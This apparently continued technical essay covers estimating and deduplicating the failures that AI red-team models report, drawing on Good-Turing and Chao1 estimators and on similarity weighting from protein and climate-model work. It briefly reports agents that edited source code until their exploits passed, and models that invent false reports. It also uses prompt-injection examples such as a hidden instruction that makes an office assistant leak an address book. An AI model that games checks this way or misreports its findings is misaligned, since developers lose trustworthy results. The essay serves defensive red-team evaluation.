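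*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses another estimator for how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have. It divides the number of kinds seen by the Good-Turing estimate of coverage, $1-f_1/n$. In the 100-report example, that gives $12/0.9\approx13$ failures, compared with 57 from Chao1. The lower figure would be right if all the failures were about equally common, but here they are not. The formula is also undefined when every report describes a different failure, because the estimated coverage is then 0.

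Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, study this instability in small samples. In one example, an open-weight model answers the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. Saudi Arabia comes up eight times, two countries come up twice each, and three come up once each. Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next answer is new at $3/15=20\%$, and Chao1 estimates $3^2/(2\times2)=2.25$ unseen answers.

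To score these estimates, Vipulanandan and colleagues assume a true unseen probability of 21%, split among 21 answers with a 1% chance each. The Good-Turing estimate is almost exactly right. They mark the Chao1 estimate of 2.25 as too high because they compare it with the one new answer they expect in five more tries. But Chao1 is usually used to estimate the number of all unseen answers, and 2.25 is far below 21. Chao1 is only a lower bound, and the number of answers that share the unseen probability can't be determined from 15 answers.

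When an estimate relies heavily on singletons, their remedy pulls it toward a neutral value, which is 50% for the unseen probability. This made estimates more stable in small samples dominated by rare items, but it can't supply the missing information either.

Good-Turing is the sounder of the two classical estimators, and it tends to err on the cautious side. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes it for deciding when to release software. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%. However, the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples, so it is an upper bound only on average and guarantees nothing for a developer with a single batch of reports.

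### Why repeated runs of one model break the assumptions

Both estimators assume that the reports are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. A red-team model can violate this assumption in several ways, some of which raise the estimates and some of which lower them.

If the software shows the model its earlier reports and tells it not to repeat them, every failure becomes a singleton, meaning it is reported only once. Good-Turing then estimates a 100% chance that the next report will describe a new failure, even if the model is about to run out of new failures to report. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe a similar problem with public bug archives, where most bugs have one entry however many people run into them. Removing duplicates before counting causes the same problem, so a developer who wants these estimates has to keep the number of reports per failure.

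If the model instead responds to each success by trying variations of it, the estimate drops too far. Sixty more reports on failure A would lower the estimated chance of a new failure from 10% to 6%, even though the model had not searched anywhere new. Kaur argues that when a tester makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, they make up one trial. By that standard, the developer should count how many separate sessions found each failure, so a hundred reports from five sessions would be a sample of five.

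Training makes the problem worse. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidates, checks them and learns from those it accepts. If nothing holds the system close to its original behavior, each round of training can multiply the advantage of early discoveries over the rest. If an undiscovered failure lost half its relative probability in each round, that probability would fall about a thousandfold after ten rounds, and the system might never find the failure. Meanwhile, there would be fewer and fewer singletons for Good-Turing to count. Avestimehr and colleagues conclude that Good-Turing measures repetition within a batch and does not estimate how many valid discoveries remain.

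They also show that false reports make up a larger share of newly accepted items as true discoveries become rare. Suppose 30% of a model's reports are false, and a checker accepts 5% of false reports and 90% of true ones. When 10% of all reports describe true failures that are new, about 14% of the newly accepted items are false. When only 1% of reports describe such failures, that share rises to 63%. Late in a long search, most of the apparent new failures could therefore be invented, and they would keep the estimate of what remains unfound from falling.

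Even when the assumptions hold, the result describes only the model's future reports. A Good-Turing estimate of 10% means that one in ten further reports from the same model, with the same instructions, should describe something new, not that 10% of users or attackers will run into an unknown failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas can draw that kind of conclusion only when the data record what users encountered, as automatic crash reports do.

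The estimate covers only places the scanner can report, as the ten repeated scans of the Pillow image library show. Figures in *The History Is the Detector* imply 1,343 reports in total, and 55 places were reported exactly once. Good-Turing puts the chance that the next report is of a new place at $55/1343\approx4\%$, so an eleventh scan should report five or six new places. That is a reasonable forecast of the next scan, but the same filter had removed thousands of candidates before every scan, so no number of repeats could reveal a bug among them.

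### Failures the model never finds

Suppose two office assistants both have the 12 failures in the example, and one of them has 500 more that only spoken commands can trigger. A red-team model that sends only text could write the same 100 reports about both. Anything calculated from those reports, including the effective number, Good-Turing and Chao1, would be the same for both assistants.

Avestimehr and colleagues prove more generally that if training never adds to what a system can generate, the system can only discover what it could have generated at the start. They add that because a language model can in principle produce almost any text, the practical limit is what it is likely to produce within the budget. In Bay and Yearick's analysis, the share of problems that a model solves at least once keeps rising with more attempts, but it levels off below 100% if the model never solves some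 problems.

Comparing two different sources can reveal some of what one of them misses. Ecologists estimate animal populations by capturing animals twice and counting how many are caught both times, and software engineers have applied the method to the bugs that two inspectors find. In the penetration-testing study, the two groups of testers made 104 and 62 distinct findings, with 46 in common. If the groups searched independently, about $46/62=74\%$ of all possible findings would be among the 104, which implies a total of about 140. Together the groups found 120, so about 20 would remain. The agent working alone made eight additional findings, which shows that the testers had missed some.

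The true total is probably higher than 140, because both groups are likely to find the easy failures and miss the hard ones. With two batches from one model, the error could be much larger. Suppose each batch contained 60 failures, 55 of them in both. The developer would have 65 distinct failures, and the estimated total would be 65.5. The search would look complete even if the model had missed hundreds of failures in both batches for the same reason.

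HoF-Bench shows such shared gaps directly because its 95 vulnerabilities are known. The best model's four searches missed 30 of them, and the other models found 19 of those 30. All ten models missed the remaining 11 in all 40 searches. Nine of the 11 were in C programs, although fewer than half of the 95 vulnerabilities were. A second set of 40 searches, without the background notes the models had received in the first, found only one of the 11.

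Even that test understates the problem. An AI system had discovered all 95 vulnerabilities, so the benchmark could not have included any that no AI system can find. Simecek and colleagues also told the models which files to examine.

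## Have such weights worked for protein sequences and climate models?

Similarity weights have helped a little with proteins, but their effect on climate forecasts is unclear. Biologists and climate scientists have used nearly the same weights for years and can test them against something outside the similarity matrix. Biologists can check predictions about a protein against its known shape, and climate scientists can withhold one model and try to predict its future climate. For proteins, the weights made the best predictions about 2% more accurate. For climate models, they were part of a method that improved forecasts by about 17%, but another part of the method may have produced most of that gain.

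### Protein sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists line up the sequences of related proteins so that matching positions fall in the same column. If two columns tend to change together, the amino acids at those positions often touch in the folded protein.

Protein sequences are far from independent, because databases cover some species much more densely than others and all species share ancestors. *Phylogenetic Weighting Does Little to Improve the Accuracy of Evolutionary Coupling Analyses* (Hockenberry and Wilke, 2019) gives an example in which, at one position, four sequences have the amino acid valine and three have threonine. Valine is more common in a plain count, but the four valine sequences are close relatives, while the threonine sequences span much more of the family tree.

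The usual remedy is to divide 1 by the number of sequences, including the sequence itself, that match it at 80% or more of their positions. The weights add up to the effective number of sequences. This is the order-0 index with every similarity rounded to 0 or 1:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j Z_{ij}},\qquad Z_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the identity is at least 80\%}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

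Hockenberry and Wilke point out that the cutoff has odd effects. Two sequences get a weight of 0.5 each whether they are 99% or 81% identical, but at 79% they get a weight of 1 each. The rule also has the bridging problem. If A and C are each 85% identical to B but only 75% identical to each other, the weights of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The three sequences together count as 1.33, although A and C alone would count as 2.

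To remove the sudden jump, Hockenberry and Wilke tried a graded version in which similarity rises linearly from 0 at 80% identity to 1 at 100%. Two sequences with 99% identity then have a similarity of 0.95 and weigh 0.51 each, while two with 81% identity weigh 0.95 each.

One study compared several weighting schemes on 150 protein families with known structures. For each family, a program scored how strongly each pair of positions seemed to be linked. The researchers then took the top-scoring pairs, as many as the protein has positions, and calculated what share of them touch in the known structure.

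| Scheme | How it sets the weights | Accuracy compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 80% cutoff | Number of close matches | 1.9% higher (median) |
| Graded similarity | Closeness of matches above 80% | 1.9% higher (median) |
| Henikoff | Rarity of the sequence's amino acid in each column | Slightly higher, not significant |
| GSC | Branch lengths in the family tree | Slightly higher, not significant |
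| ACL | Family tree treated as an electrical circuit | Generally poor |

These results include a standard correction that rescales the scores after the program has run. With equal weights, that correction alone more than doubled the median accuracy. The best weights raised accuracy by 44% without the correction, but made very little difference with it.

The test was also not very sensitive to the choice of weights. The schemes gave individual sequences quite different weights, but all except ACL predicted contacts about equally well. Hockenberry and Wilke randomly cut each family to at most 1,001 sequences, which left each sequence with fewer close relatives and may have reduced the benefit of weighting.

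The test also did not check whether the effective number is an accurate count. The program uses that number only to set how strongly it shrinks its estimates toward zero. The 80% cutoff became standard because it gives good predictions, but Hockenberry and Wilke say it is unclear why it works so well. They suspect that sequences less than about 80% identical have evolved almost independently.

### Why shared ancestry is hard to remove

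Shared ancestry can mislead even when the sequences no longer look alike. Suppose an early ancestor acquired two unrelated mutations, and half of its descendants inherited both. The two alignment columns seem to change together, although the two positions never touch in the protein. If the descendants have since drifted to 50% identity, the cutoff rule counts each of them in full, so one coincidence looks like hundreds of independent observations. Red-team reports can have the same problem when one false assumption about a test account leads to ten reports that look nothing alike.

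In *On the effect of phylogenetic correlations in coevolution-based contact prediction in proteins*, Rodriguez Horta and Weigt (2021) argue that simple corrections such as down-weighting cannot capture these nested family relationships. They also suggest that recent studies find little benefit from weighting because a widely used protein database now contains fewer redundant sequences than a decade earlier.

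They measured the effect of ancestry instead of trying to remove it. They shuffled the amino acids within each column, then kept swapping entries until the distances between sequences closely matched the real ones. The shuffled data preserved the pattern of relatedness but contained no real links between positions, so any link the program found in it was false.

The strongest links in the real data were much stronger than any in the shuffled data, so ancestry hardly affected the best predictions. But the false links in the shuffled data were about as strong as the first wrong predictions from the real data. In the larger families, about 70% of the top 100 predictions were correct. Rodriguez Horta and Weigt estimate that removing the effects of ancestry could raise that share above 90%. This is a best case, because their calculation used the known structures to decide which scores to correct.

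### Climate models

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from climate centers around the world. Its fifth and sixth rounds are called CMIP5 and CMIP6. The centers borrow code from each other, so several models may be near-copies. A plain average gives extra weight to the models with the most copies.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argued that it was time to abandon this "model democracy". Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, use an updated version of their scheme, in which the weight of model $i$ is proportional to

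$$w_i=\frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}} .$$

The numerator is larger for models that perform better. $D_i$ is the distance between the model's simulation of the past and real observations, and $\sigma_D$ sets how quickly the weight falls with that distance. The denominator adds 1 for the model itself and a similarity between 0 and 1 for every other model. If the numerator is replaced by 1, the formula gives the neighbour-discounted weight.

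$S_{ij}$ is the distance between two models' simulated climates, and $\sigma_S$ is the similarity radius. The bell curve gives a similarity of 0.78 at half the radius, 0.37 at the radius and 0.02 at twice the radius. A plain exponential, $e^{-S_{ij}/\sigma_S}$, would give 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14. The bell curve thus gives near-copies a higher similarity than the exponential does, and unrelated models a lower one.

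### Calibration on known relatives

Climate scientists can choose the radius using models whose relationships they already know. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017) did this in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, when preparing weights for a US government climate assessment. They looked for a radius at which each of $n$ known variants would weigh about $1/n$, while two models with no obvious relatives, HadCM3 and INMCM4, would keep nearly all their weight. The table compares the published weights with these targets and adds one pair, IPSL-CM5A, that was not among the reference models.

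| Models | Target weight of each | Actual weight of each | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI-ESM, 3 variants | 0.33 | 0.35 to 0.38 | 1.09 |
| MIROC-ESM, 2 variants | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| GISS-E2, 4 variants | 0.25 | 0.37 to 0.38 | 1.51 |
| HadCM3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| INMCM4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| IPSL-CM5A, 2 variants | 0.50 | 0.79 and 0.83 | 1.62 |

The calibration works well for MPI-ESM and MIROC-ESM, and barely changes the weights of the two unrelated models. The four GISS-E2 variants count as 1.51 models in total, which may be reasonable because two of them use a different ocean model from the other two. But the two IPSL-CM5A variants count as 1.62 models even though they use the same atmosphere, land, ocean and ice components, which shows that a radius that suits some models known to be related can miss others.

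The published weights for all 41 models add up to about 28, which is their order-0 effective number. Nobody knows the correct total, so it can only be checked against the models known to be related.

Brunner and colleagues calibrated their radius on repeated runs of the same model, which show how far apart two such runs can be. The runs start from slightly different conditions, so any difference between them is due to chance variations in the simulated weather.

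Brunner and colleagues then tested the weights by entering one run of a model as if it were a new model. If the runs were identical and no other models were related, the original's weight should fall by half. MIROC6's weight, which had no close relatives to reduce it beforehand, fell by almost half, and no other model's weight changed. The weight of MPI-ESM1-2-HR, which has many relatives, fell by only about 20%. The formula would produce that drop if the model's similarity sum was already about 4, since an exact copy would lower its weight from 1/4 to 1/5.

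The weights of several other models also fell when the MPI copy was added. Most of them shared components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, so Brunner and colleagues consider the drop largely appropriate. But one of them, MRI-ESM2-0, had no obvious connection to MPI-ESM1-2-HR. In the same way, a distinct failure loses weight when a red-team model writes more reports that describe a different failure in similar words.

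A radius that is far too large does less harm in an average than in a count. Brunner and colleagues explain that the models get equal weights if the radius is very small, because they all seem independent, and also if it is very large, because they all seem to be copies. In both cases, a weighted average would return to its unweighted value. An effective number would rise to the number of models with a very small radius and fall to 1 with a very large one.

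### How much of the 17% comes from discounting copies?

Brunner and colleagues tested the combined weights by treating each of 27 CMIP5 models in turn as the real Earth. They weighted the CMIP6 models by how well each matched the CMIP5 model's simulated past, then compared the weighted forecast with the CMIP5 model's simulated future. To make the test fair, they left out CMIP6 models directly related to that CMIP5 model.

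The weighted forecasts scored about 17% better on average than unweighted ones. The median gain was between 12% and 22%, depending on the period and the emissions scenario. In about 15% of cases the weighting made the forecast worse, by up to roughly 25%.

This result doesn't show how much the independence weights, which discount copies, contributed. An earlier test used only the performance weights, with CMIP6 models standing in for the real Earth, and found median gains of up to 25%. The two tests used different models as the truth, so the difference between their results wouldn't isolate the effect of the discount. Brunner and colleagues did not report a forecast test of the independence weights alone.

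Performance probably accounts for most of the change in Brunner and colleagues' real forecast. With high emissions, the weights lowered expected end-of-century warming from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. The researchers attribute this to poor performance scores for some of the models that warm most. The independence part changed most models' weights by less than half, but more than doubled MIROC6's.

The two parts can also work against each other, because good models tend to have more copies. In Sanderson and colleagues' table, MPI-ESM-P has one of the highest performance weights, 1.54, but its relatives reduce its combined weight to 0.56. INMCM4 has a lower performance weight, 1.13, but almost no close relatives, so its combined weight is 1.08. Sanderson and colleagues partly attribute their weighting's only moderate effect on projections to this trade-off.

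### Resemblance or ancestry?

A developer can discount copies by how similar they look or by where they came from. Both approaches exist for climate models, and they sometimes give different results for which models are related.

Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*, identified families of climate models by comparing 101-year averages of simulated temperature and air pressure. They ignored regions where different models gave nearly the same result or where runs of one model varied a lot. They counted models as a family if the models were closer to each other than to any outsider and their median distance was below 0.56. They chose that threshold partly to avoid merging most of CMIP6 into one large family, and they acknowledge that it is subjective. They sorted 37 CMIP6 models into 19 groups and 29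 CMIP5 models into 20.

The groups mostly matched what the centers had published about their models, but there were exceptions:

- MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L share an atmospheric component, yet they were further apart than most pairs of supposedly independent models.
- Models from two French centers, CNRM and IPSL, formed one family without a shared atmospheric component. Merrifield and colleagues suggest that collaboration or similar ocean components could explain this.
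- GFDL-CM3 was closer to models from other centers than to two models from its own.

In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) used publications and other documentation to trace how 167 models had inherited code, mainly for the atmosphere. Their method gives each of the oldest ancestors an equal share of the weight, then divides that share at every branch until it reaches the current models.

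Kuma and colleagues argue that similar output is an unreliable sign of dependence, since two models may agree because both are right. But grouping models by ancestry also requires judgment. Two of their largest families had a common ancestor, but they separated them because the split happened early and both families had become large and diverse. Their 2022 draft listed 14 families, while a later presentation, *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023), lists 12 main ones.

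Both approaches reduce a puzzling difference between CMIP5 and CMIP6 in climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. When Merrifield and colleagues weighted each family equally, the CMIP6 median fell by 0.43°C, and the gap between the two rounds shrank by more than 60%. In Kuma and colleagues' draft, weighting by code ancestry reduced the gap between the averages from 0.47°C to 0.06°C.

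This suggests that over-represented families explain much of the difference, but it doesn't prove that the weighted values are closer to the truth. Weighting by ancestry widened the gap in another quantity, the initial heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide. Weighting by code ancestry roughly halved the overall difference in climate feedbacks between the rounds, while giving each institute or country an equal share increased it.

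Resemblance is also an imperfect guide to ancestry among AI models. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compares images from 18 image-generating models whose relationships are documented. Across all 153 pairs, the distance between two models' outputs had a correlation of only 0.46 with their distance in the family tree.

### What carries over to red-team reports

Developers can calibrate a similarity matrix on reports whose relationships they know. The closest equivalent to repeated climate runs would be several reports that a model writes from the same evidence of one failure. If five such reports count as three failures, the matrix is too strict. The calibration also needs pairs known to be unrelated, like the climate models HadCM3 and INMCM4, to catch false matches. These could be reports of failures that need separate fixes but that the model describes in the same template. The duplicates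 should include reports of one failure found through different attacks. Rewordings alone might be too easy to match, and the matrix could still miss related pairs like the two IPSL-CM5A models.

The climate formula also includes a performance weight, which the order-0 index lacks. It lowers the combined weight of a poor climate model that gets a high independence weight because it resembles no other model. For red-team reports, a developer should instead reject false reports before weighting, because multiplying by a quality score would make a true failure count as less than one.

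It is harder to find an outcome to test a failure count against. Protein contacts and withheld climate models are used to test predictions, which can improve even if the effective number is wrong. Testing a failure count requires reports with known causes. Climate scientists' practice of leaving out close relatives also matters here, because the matrix will seem more accurate than it is if rewordings of the same report appear in both the calibration set and the test set.

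Provenance should be much easier to record for reports than for climate models. Kuma and colleagues had to reconstruct the models' provenance from the literature, partly because few climate models have public source code. Red-teaming software can log which session produced each report, which earlier reports the model was shown, and which attack it was varying.

Provenance can't replace similarity in a count of distinct failures, because two unrelated sessions may find the same failure and one session may find twenty different ones. If each session had a total weight of one, as each family of climate models does, those twenty failures would count as one. Provenance is more useful for judging how independent the evidence is, although the sessions all use the same model and may share mistakes that a log of sessions would not reveal.

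## How can duplicates be discounted without losing distinct failures?

A developer can discount duplicates fairly safely by using the weights only to decide what people read first, and by testing the causes of the reported failures to decide which reports to merge. The developer has to split compound reports and set aside false ones before weighting, because the index can't correct either problem afterward.

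### Split, then reproduce

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software. One finding, in the FreeBSD operating system, has a title that names two bugs and has two CVE records (public identifiers for vulnerabilities). Counting findings would count the two bugs as one. Counting CVE records isn't reliable either, because at least three other findings have two records but only one bug in the title.

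Splitting a compound report into one claim per cause also solves the bridging problem. In the earlier example, a fourth report that chained three known failures lowered the order-0 number from 3 to 2.4. If that report is split into three claims, each identical to a different one of the first three reports, there are six claims with a weight of 0.5 each, and the total is 3 again.

Reports have to be split by cause. An office assistant that obeys a hidden instruction and then leaks an address book has one failure with one consequence, and Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) treats a cause and its consequence as duplicates. Splitting reports isn't yet routine. Elastic, a software company that pays outsiders to report security flaws, lists reports with several vulnerabilities among the things its AI system should handle better (*Agents vs. agents*).

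The next step is to reproduce each claim, which can remove false reports like the ten that doubled the effective number in the 100-report example. Anthropic found that telling a second model to disprove each finding roughly halved the rate of findings that nobody could exploit. Requiring that model to build a working exploit brought false positives close to zero. The second model should not see the first model's reasoning, because it may just agree with it.

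A successful reproduction may not show a real failure. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes agents that edited the source code until their exploit worked. Cloudflare therefore runs every test on the original code and treats any finding without a working test as fake.

That last rule probably discards some real bugs. Anthropic warns that a failed reproduction doesn't prove a report false, and an AI model may fail on one attempt and not on the next. At Elastic, about half of attempted reproductions confirm the finding, and the rest often fail because the researcher tested an old version. A developer could keep unreproduced reports on a separate list and calculate the effective number from the reproduced ones.

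### Compare causes

Most working systems start with a comparison that takes little compute and then use a language model. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes FuzzingBrain, which came fourth in a US government contest for AI systems that find and patch bugs. FuzzingBrain gave each crashing input a signature, the file and line where the program crashed, and treated inputs with the same signature as duplicates. If the signatures differed, three language models compared the crash reports, and the inputs counted as duplicates if at least two models classified them that way.

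The vote could only add merges. It didn't cover inputs with matching signatures, so two bugs that crashed on the same line were counted as one. Distinct bugs can easily be reported at the same line. On Anthropic's dashboard, one finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP has two CVE records, and its listed location is a line in the error-detection tool's own code, where many unrelated bugs could appear to crash.

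A vote also helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If each model wrongly matched 5% of unrelated pairs and their errors were independent, at least two would agree on a false match in 0.7% of those pairs. With the correlation that Kohli measured among language-model judges, the rate would be at least 2%.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes duplicates earlier, when a model has only described a suspicious point in the code. A small model compares each new point's function, vulnerability type and description with those already recorded. In tests on software with 40 known vulnerabilities, this cut 1,277 suspicious points to 1,030. The effect varied widely by codebase, with one falling from 54 points to 12 and another only from 487 to 465. These figures don't show how many merges were correct, but the system found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities, so wrong merges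 hid at most four of them.

FuzzingBrain V2 describes each location by the program's logic because language models often invent line numbers. Invented line numbers are a problem for the first pass that Anthropic suggests, which looks for findings in the same file and category that are within ten lines of each other. Merging these findings automatically could also combine two independent bugs in one short function, which Anthropic's rules for the second pass treat as distinct. Under those rules, which depend on the fix, a check missing from two pages of a website is one failure if a single global check would cover both, and two if each page needs its own repair.

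Cloudflare uses the simpler comparison more cautiously. Its 13,841 findings in June 2026 formed about 96 million pairs, far too many for a language model to compare. Code therefore lists a few possible duplicates for each finding, based on shared files, functions or rare words, and an agent judges whether one fix would close several of them. The list may omit a duplicate, but findings are never merged on the basis of the list alone.

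People can make the final decision about which reports are duplicates, with help from AI. HackerOne, a bug bounty company, has a tool that suggests matches to its analysts. In HackerOne's product announcement *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, Pearson and Russchen report that 80% to 95% of the tool's suggestions were right. If the tool merged reports automatically at that accuracy, 5% to 20% of the merges would be wrong.

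A developer could require each red-team report to have separate fields for the safeguard that failed, the smallest change that would stop the attack, and the consequence. Reports would then be compared only on the safeguard and the change, so the three office-assistant reports about the address book, the invoice and the meeting would match. These fields are still a model's guess about the cause, so someone should correct them if a test contradicts them.

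### Calibrate on labelled pairs

The comparison needs testing on many pairs of reports whose causes people have established, much as climate scientists calibrate their weights on models with known relatives. If a judge makes no false matches on 100 unrelated pairs, its true false-match rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Even a 1% rate badly distorts the weights in a large set. Ruling that out takes about 300 unrelated pairs without a false match, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

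Most random pairs will be easy to judge, so the developer should also label extra pairs that look alike but have different causes, and measure the error rate on them separately. The pairs should cover every type of failure. Elastic tuned its system on a sample of 300 reports and raised its accuracy on that sample from 75% to 84%. When it ran the system on more than 3,300 reports, it found problems that had not shown up in the sample, including too many wrongly rejected reports of cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page).

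Calibrated scores can still give the wrong count. Suppose the developer converts each score to the probability that two reports share a failure, and uses these probabilities as similarities. If $S_i$ is the number of reports on report $i$'s failure, itself included, the number of distinct failures is the sum of $1/S_i$. The index replaces each $S_i$ with its expected value, which can only lower the result or leave it unchanged:

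$$\sum_i\frac{1}{E[S_i]}\le E\Big[\sum_i\frac{1}{S_i}\Big].$$

Suppose 60 reports certainly describe failure A and one more has a 10% chance of describing a different failure. The expected number of failures is 1.1, but the order-0 diversity is 1.003. A better method is to draw many possible groupings of the reports according to the probabilities and count the failures in each. About one draw in ten would give two failures, and the spread of the counts would show how uncertain the count is.

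### Read the least typical reports and delete nothing

After reading every critical report, a team can use the weights to order the rest. In the 100-report example, the eight unusual reports, plus one report each on failures A and B, cover ten of the 12 failures. The other two failures are in a group of 62 reports that all look like reports of failure A.

Weights can also help the team find the two disguised reports if it compares weights only within that group. Those two have slightly higher weights than the reports on A, so a team that started with the least typical reports in the group would read them first.

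This works only when the reports in the group are very similar to one another. If the model writes about A in six styles and the disguised reports use one of them, all 50 reports in the other five styles have higher weights than the disguised ones. Sorting each style separately puts the disguised reports first again in their group of 12. Real scores are noisier than these, so it makes sense to read several of the least typical reports in each group and a few others at random.

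Reports with low weights should stay on file. FuzzingBrain V2 merges duplicates by combining their sources and keeping the higher confidence score. Its checking model rejected 938 suspicious points, but the system still used them to create new test inputs, and an input created from one of those points exposed a real vulnerability.

It should also be easy to undo a merge or add one later. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three published totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to duplicate other Anthropic findings. Anthropic marked these as duplicates but kept them in its public ledger. Cloudflare reopens the old record when a scan finds the same bug again.

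### What it costs to check the discounted reports

If the team instead reads $n$ of the 62 lookalike reports at random, the chance of missing both disguised failures is

$$\frac{(62-n)(61-n)}{62\times61}.$$

The table uses Elastic's estimate that an engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report.

| Reports read | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding both | Engineer time |
|---|---|---|---|
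| 20 | 54% | 10% | 10 to 20 hours |
| 48 | 95% | 60% | 24 to 48 hours |
| 61 | 100% | 97% | 31 to 61 hours |

A sample of 20 reports misses both failures about 46% of the time. The team has to read 48 reports for a 95% chance of catching at least one, and 61 of the 62 for the same chance of catching both. If all 20 sampled reports describe A, the team can rule out eight or more disguised reports in the group with 95% confidence, but not seven.

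The engineer would probably read faster after seeing a few reports on A. With HackerOne's tool, analysts took a median of 62 seconds to check a report for duplicates, so at that rate all 62 reports would take about an hour. But a different failure described in A's wording could easily be missed in a one-minute check.

### Test one fix on every report

Repairing failure A and repeating all 62 attacks would be more reliable than sampling. If the repair affects only A, 60 of the attacks will stop working and the other two will still succeed, so people will have only two reports to read. Anthropic recommends a version of this check, in which the developer tests whether the patch for one finding also stops the exploits for others. At Elastic's $0.80 to $4.90 per reproduction, repeating all 62 attacks once would cost about $50 to $300, not counting the work of writing the fix.

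The count depends on how broad the fix is. If the developer makes an office assistant ignore all email, every attack by email will fail, and several distinct failures will look like one. But if the fix blocks only a single phrase, most rewordings will still work, and one failure will look like many. The rules of the contest FuzzingBrain entered addressed both problems. According to Sheng and colleagues, the patched software had to pass its normal tests, and the patch had to stop every valid proof of that vulnerability, including those from rival teams.

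With an AI model, the developer should also repeat each attack several times. If a disguised failure works on 70% of attempts, one repeat would miss it 30% of the time, but four would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

Repeating old attacks can't reveal failures that A prevented the red-team model from reaching. FuzzingBrain V2 missed one vulnerability because it found a similar, shallower bug and stopped searching. The developer should therefore run the red-team model again after each major fix.

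### Show the uncertainty

Much of the uncertainty about a batch of reports comes from the similarity scores. A developer should therefore give the order-0 number for every cutoff or scale that the labelled pairs can't rule out, with the other orders beside it. Showing every possible setting would be useless, because the results could range from 1 to the total number of reports.

Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, report such a range for 73 websites that students built with the same AI tool. The sites formed between three and twelve clusters, depending on the settings. The researchers warn that their measures do not establish "a literal number of designs", yet their introduction says the 73 projects "reduce to roughly a dozen recurring designs". Readers will probably take an effective number literally too unless the range appears beside it.

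*The Decomposition of Similarity-Based Diversity and its Bias Correction* (Marcon, Zhang and Hérault, 2014) follows Leinster and Cobbold in showing how the diversity index changes with both its order and the similarity scale. For trees in French Guiana, the order-1 diversity number was 134 with similarity ignored and 3.68 at the chosen scale, the one that made the similarities vary most. Choosing the scale this way is reasonable when nobody knows the right one, but labelled pairs of reports are a better guide because they show whether the reports share a cause.

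They also correct the index for types missing from a sample. The corrected number estimates the diversity of everything the source could produce, so it should appear beside the count of failures found so far and not replace it. One of their two estimators works better at low orders. It first multiplies each type's share by the estimated coverage $C$, the probability that the next report describes a known type. It then divides each type's contribution by the chance that the sample would include that type. If people have sorted the reports perfectly and different failures have a similarity of 0, the order-0 estimate is

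$$1+\sum_i\frac{1-Cp_i}{1-(1-Cp_i)^n}.$$

In the 100-report example, $C$ is 0.9 and the estimate is 18.8 failures, while the reports contain 12. At order 2, the estimator that works better at high orders changes the result only from 2.22 to 2.24. The correction therefore matters most at order 0, but it is also least certain there, since Chao1 estimated 57 failures from the same reports. Marcon and colleagues tested their estimators on samples from a nearly complete forest census, but they plot results only for orders 0.5 and 1.5.

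The correction also requires reports to be grouped into types, because if every report is its own type, the estimated coverage is 0 and the formula divides by zero. It assumes that unseen types are about as similar to the others as the known types are to each other, which may not be true.

An ordinary bootstrap would give a misleading interval. It repeatedly draws 100 reports from the original 100, with replacement, and recalculates the index. Each draw leaves out about 37 reports on average and includes others more than once, and the extra copies add nothing at order 0. In the 100-report example with no background similarity, the index would average about 7.2, compared with the original value of 10.1. Only about one draw in forty would contain all eight unusual reports, so the original value would lie at the top of the interval.

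Random groupings based on calibrated probabilities avoid this problem because they keep every report. They measure uncertainty only about the current batch. The developer has to run the red-team model again to learn how much another batch would differ.

### When is a merge worth the risk?

Wrongly merging two reports is the more serious error because it can hide a failure, while treating duplicates as distinct usually just wastes a review. Similarly, Ellis, who worked on the report queues at the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, writes in *Needle problem?* (2026) that wrongly accepting a report wastes an hour, but wrongly rejecting one means missing the bug.

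Suppose two reports share a failure with probability $p$, a false merge costs $M$ and a false split costs $R$. Merging them has the lower expected cost only if $(1-p)M<pR$, which means

$$p>\frac{M}{M+R}.$$

If missing a failure is as bad as losing 100 hours of work and an extra review takes one hour, the developer should merge two reports only when at least 99% sure they describe the same failure. HackerOne's suggestions are 80% to 95% accurate, which is good enough to show to an analyst but not to apply automatically. Keeping the merged reports and repeating their attacks after the fix makes a false merge less harmful, because the hidden failure will usually reappear. If the delay is only as bad as losing ten hours of work, the threshold falls to 91%.

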